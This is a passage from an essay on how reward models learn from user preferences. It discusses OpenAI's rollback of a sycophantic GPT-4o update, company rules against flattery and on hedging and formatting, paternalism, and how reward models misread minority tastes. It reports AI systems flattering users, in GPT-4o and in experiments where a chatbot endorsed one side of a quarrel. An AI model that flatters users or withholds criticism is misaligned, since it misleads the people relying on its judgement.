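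OpenAI justified overriding that approval on the grounds that the model broke the company's published rules against sycophancy and raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

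The appeal to long-term satisfaction is the easiest to accept because it relies on the users' own judgement. Users may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time and find it irritating by the twentieth, but the buttons record only their reaction to each answer. Still, neither statement gives figures showing that users came to like the model less or that it harmed them, so an outsider can't tell how far OpenAI corrected its users' mistake and how far it replaced their taste with its own.

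In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the ratings as evidence and kept the authority for itself, saying "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It has since committed to blocking a release because of testers' impressions even when users' reactions look good. That is a sensible precaution if flattery wins approval easily. But OpenAI describes its testers' work as partly a matter of "judgment and taste", so the same power would let a few employees block a harmless style they disliked.

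### The companies' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, sets out the rule that GPT-4o had broken. In the October 2025 version, a model may sympathise with a user's opinion but shouldn't change its own position just to agree, or tell white lies to make the user feel better. If someone asks about a haiku, the model can praise its vivid details but should also mention that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The rule allows praise but not leaving out the criticism, which fits the experiments on flattery, where missing information seemed to do more damage than a pleasant tone.

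OpenAI ranks hedged and unhedged answers in the same order as Fein and colleagues, and both place declining to answer below a hedged right answer but above a hedged wrong one. OpenAI says models should express doubt whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, normally in words instead of percentages. For a user who gets dizzy on standing up, its example of a bad answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension." The good answer presents this as the typical cause and explains when to see a doctor. By the same reasoning, "Your sore throat comes from a virus" breaks the rule no matter how many annotators prefer it.

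OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". These changes are compatible because a model can hedge too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. A reward model with one fixed bonus or penalty for hedging couldn't correct both faults.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In its May 2026 release notes, OpenAI promised "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" from GPT-5.5 Instant.

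Anthropic has been more specific about formatting. Its *System Prompts* are standing instructions for its model Claude in the company's own apps, and are only part of its guidance. A 2025 version told Claude not to use bullet points or numbered lists in reports, documents or explanations unless the user asked for them, and said that a few sentences could be enough in casual conversation. Under a later wording, reproduced in *Delta prompts*, Claude should use the minimum formatting that keeps an answer clear. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* shows that the rules on lists were unchanged in April 2026.

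According to O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, Anthropic also had a rule against flattery, which banned Claude Sonnet 4 from opening a reply by calling the user's question or idea good, great or fascinating. The article links this rule to the GPT-4o episode. That link is plausible, but it is a guess. Checking an opening sentence is much easier than judging whether praise is honest, as OpenAI's rule requires. But the ban also covers deserved praise, and a reply can follow it and still flatter the user later.

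These rules can conflict with what people choose. In the matched pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people's votes suggested that a list should score about 1.4 points higher than the same answer in prose. A reward model that enforced Anthropic's rule would have to score the list lower when the answer is an explanation. A reward model that added half a point for the list would give it too little credit by people's choices and too much by Anthropic's rule.

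### The charge of paternalism

Overriding someone's choice for her own good is paternalism, and OpenAI acted partly for users' own good when it withdrew a model they had approved of. Coyne acknowledges that extension risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves the decision to a few unelected designers. The charge of paternalism is strongest when the user has made no mistake. If the bakery owner knows the praise is empty and enjoys it anyway, a company that withholds it acts as if it knows better than she does what she should enjoy.

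One reply is that correcting a mistake helps people get what they already want. If the bakery owner wants a sound plan, telling her about the missing rent doesn't override her wishes. This is right, but it applies only if she was mistaken, and her choice alone doesn't show that she was.

Developers can also reply that they have to choose some default. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for code without specifying a style. The model must either explain the code or just supply it. But the need for a default doesn't justify any particular one, and a company could adopt whatever most users choose.

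Some flattery also affects other people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were less willing to make amends after a chatbot endorsed their side of a quarrel. A company that discourages such endorsement to protect the other person isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for the user's own good.

The most practical reply is to let users override the rule. In OpenAI's scheme, hints from the context can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. OpenAI says it makes as many of its rules as possible guidelines, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In the October 2025 version, expressing uncertainty is a guideline, while the rules against sycophancy and lying are user-level. So the bakery owner's obvious pleasure in praise would not override the rule against sycophancy, but a request for a pep talk could.

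It makes sense to distinguish between asking for praise and giving it a thumbs-up. Someone who asks for praise whatever the merits of her plan knows that the praise isn't a verdict on it, but a thumbs-up doesn't show that the user knows this.

OpenAI also wants its models to point out when a conversation may conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect her decision. By default, the models are to assume that those goals include learning, self-improvement and seeking the truth. This normative assumption is reasonable for someone with a business plan, but less so for someone who wants to chat after work.

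Companies can also answer the charge of elitism by involving the public. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. According to its release notes, a September 2025 revision of the Model Spec drew on public input. By Coyne's test, such input is only evidence unless the company has agreed to follow it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give the public more say. They propose that everyone affected by AI systems negotiate and agree on standards suited to the systems' social roles. Patients and doctors might well agree that a medical AI must indicate when an answer is uncertain. They would probably find it harder to agree on whether it should use numbered lists, but they may not need to, since it can give one patient a list and another a paragraph.

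### When a minority looks like noise

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is going to read it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, including who the annotator is, what instructions she had, and her random mistakes. A standard reward model can't distinguish between these influences.

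Suppose 70 out of 100 readers always choose a list, and the other 30, who listen to answers read aloud, always choose prose. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the list scores 0.85 points higher than prose. The gap would be the same if all 100 readers preferred lists but each picked prose by mistake 30 per cent of the time, so the minority's choices look like mistakes by people who prefer lists.

Asking each reader twice would distinguish fixed tastes from random slips. Readers with fixed tastes would make the same choice both times, while those who chose with random slips would do so only 58 per cent of the time. But the reward model is trained without information about which choices came from the same person. Common ways of cleaning the data make this problem worse. If the developer shows each pair to three readers and keeps the majority choice, the list wins 78 per cent of the time and its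 lead grows to 1.29 points.

The outcome can also be bad on average, because a choice doesn't show how much someone cares. If the list benefits each of the 70 by 0.2 points and harms each of the 30 by two points, giving it to everyone leaves readers an average of 0.46 points worse off.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

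The answer most people prefer doesn't always get the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. Suppose 60 readers like a list best, then prose, then a table, while 40 like prose best, then a table, then a list. The list beats each alternative 60 per cent of the time. Prose beats the list only 40 per cent of the time but always beats the table, so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model scores prose highest, although most readers prefer the list.

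Annotators can exploit this rule. If the 60 who like lists pretended to prefer tables to prose, the average for prose would fall to 40 per cent and the list would come first.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this method on Anthropic's data, which combine judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and it detected where the two conflicted. A developer who saw a wide range for an answer in list form could tell that people disagree about it, but not whether they have different tastes or some of them are mistaken.

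### What user settings can and can't fix

If the reward model knows what each reader wants, the 70 readers can have lists and the 30 can have prose, and nobody needs to decide which group is right. Chatbots already offer some of this choice. By January 2026, ChatGPT's users could choose a style and adjust its warmth and use of emojis, according to the release notes. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *System Prompts* mentions settings for tone, formatting and writing style.

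Personalisation works less well when people choose a cue by mistake. Suppose 40 out of 100 users like a firm tone for its own sake, 30 choose it because they wrongly think firm answers are more reliable, and 30 prefer hedged answers. A system that learns from each user's past choices will give firm answers to 70 of them. It will predict everyone's choices better than a single reward model could, but the 30 who misjudge firm answers will keep getting answers that mislead them. Their ratings will give the developer little reason to suspect a problem, because they are getting what they tend to choose. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

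A setting the user chooses is safer than one the system infers from her ratings, if she understands what it does. A "confident" setting could mean fewer apologies or fewer warnings that the answer might be wrong. A developer could remove the apologies and still keep the "probably" in the plain sore-throat answer. A warm setting could let a chatbot encourage the bakery owner while still telling her about the missing rent.

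Many people will never open the settings. OpenAI said in spring 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Even if one in ten had changed the style, 450 million would still have received the company's default.
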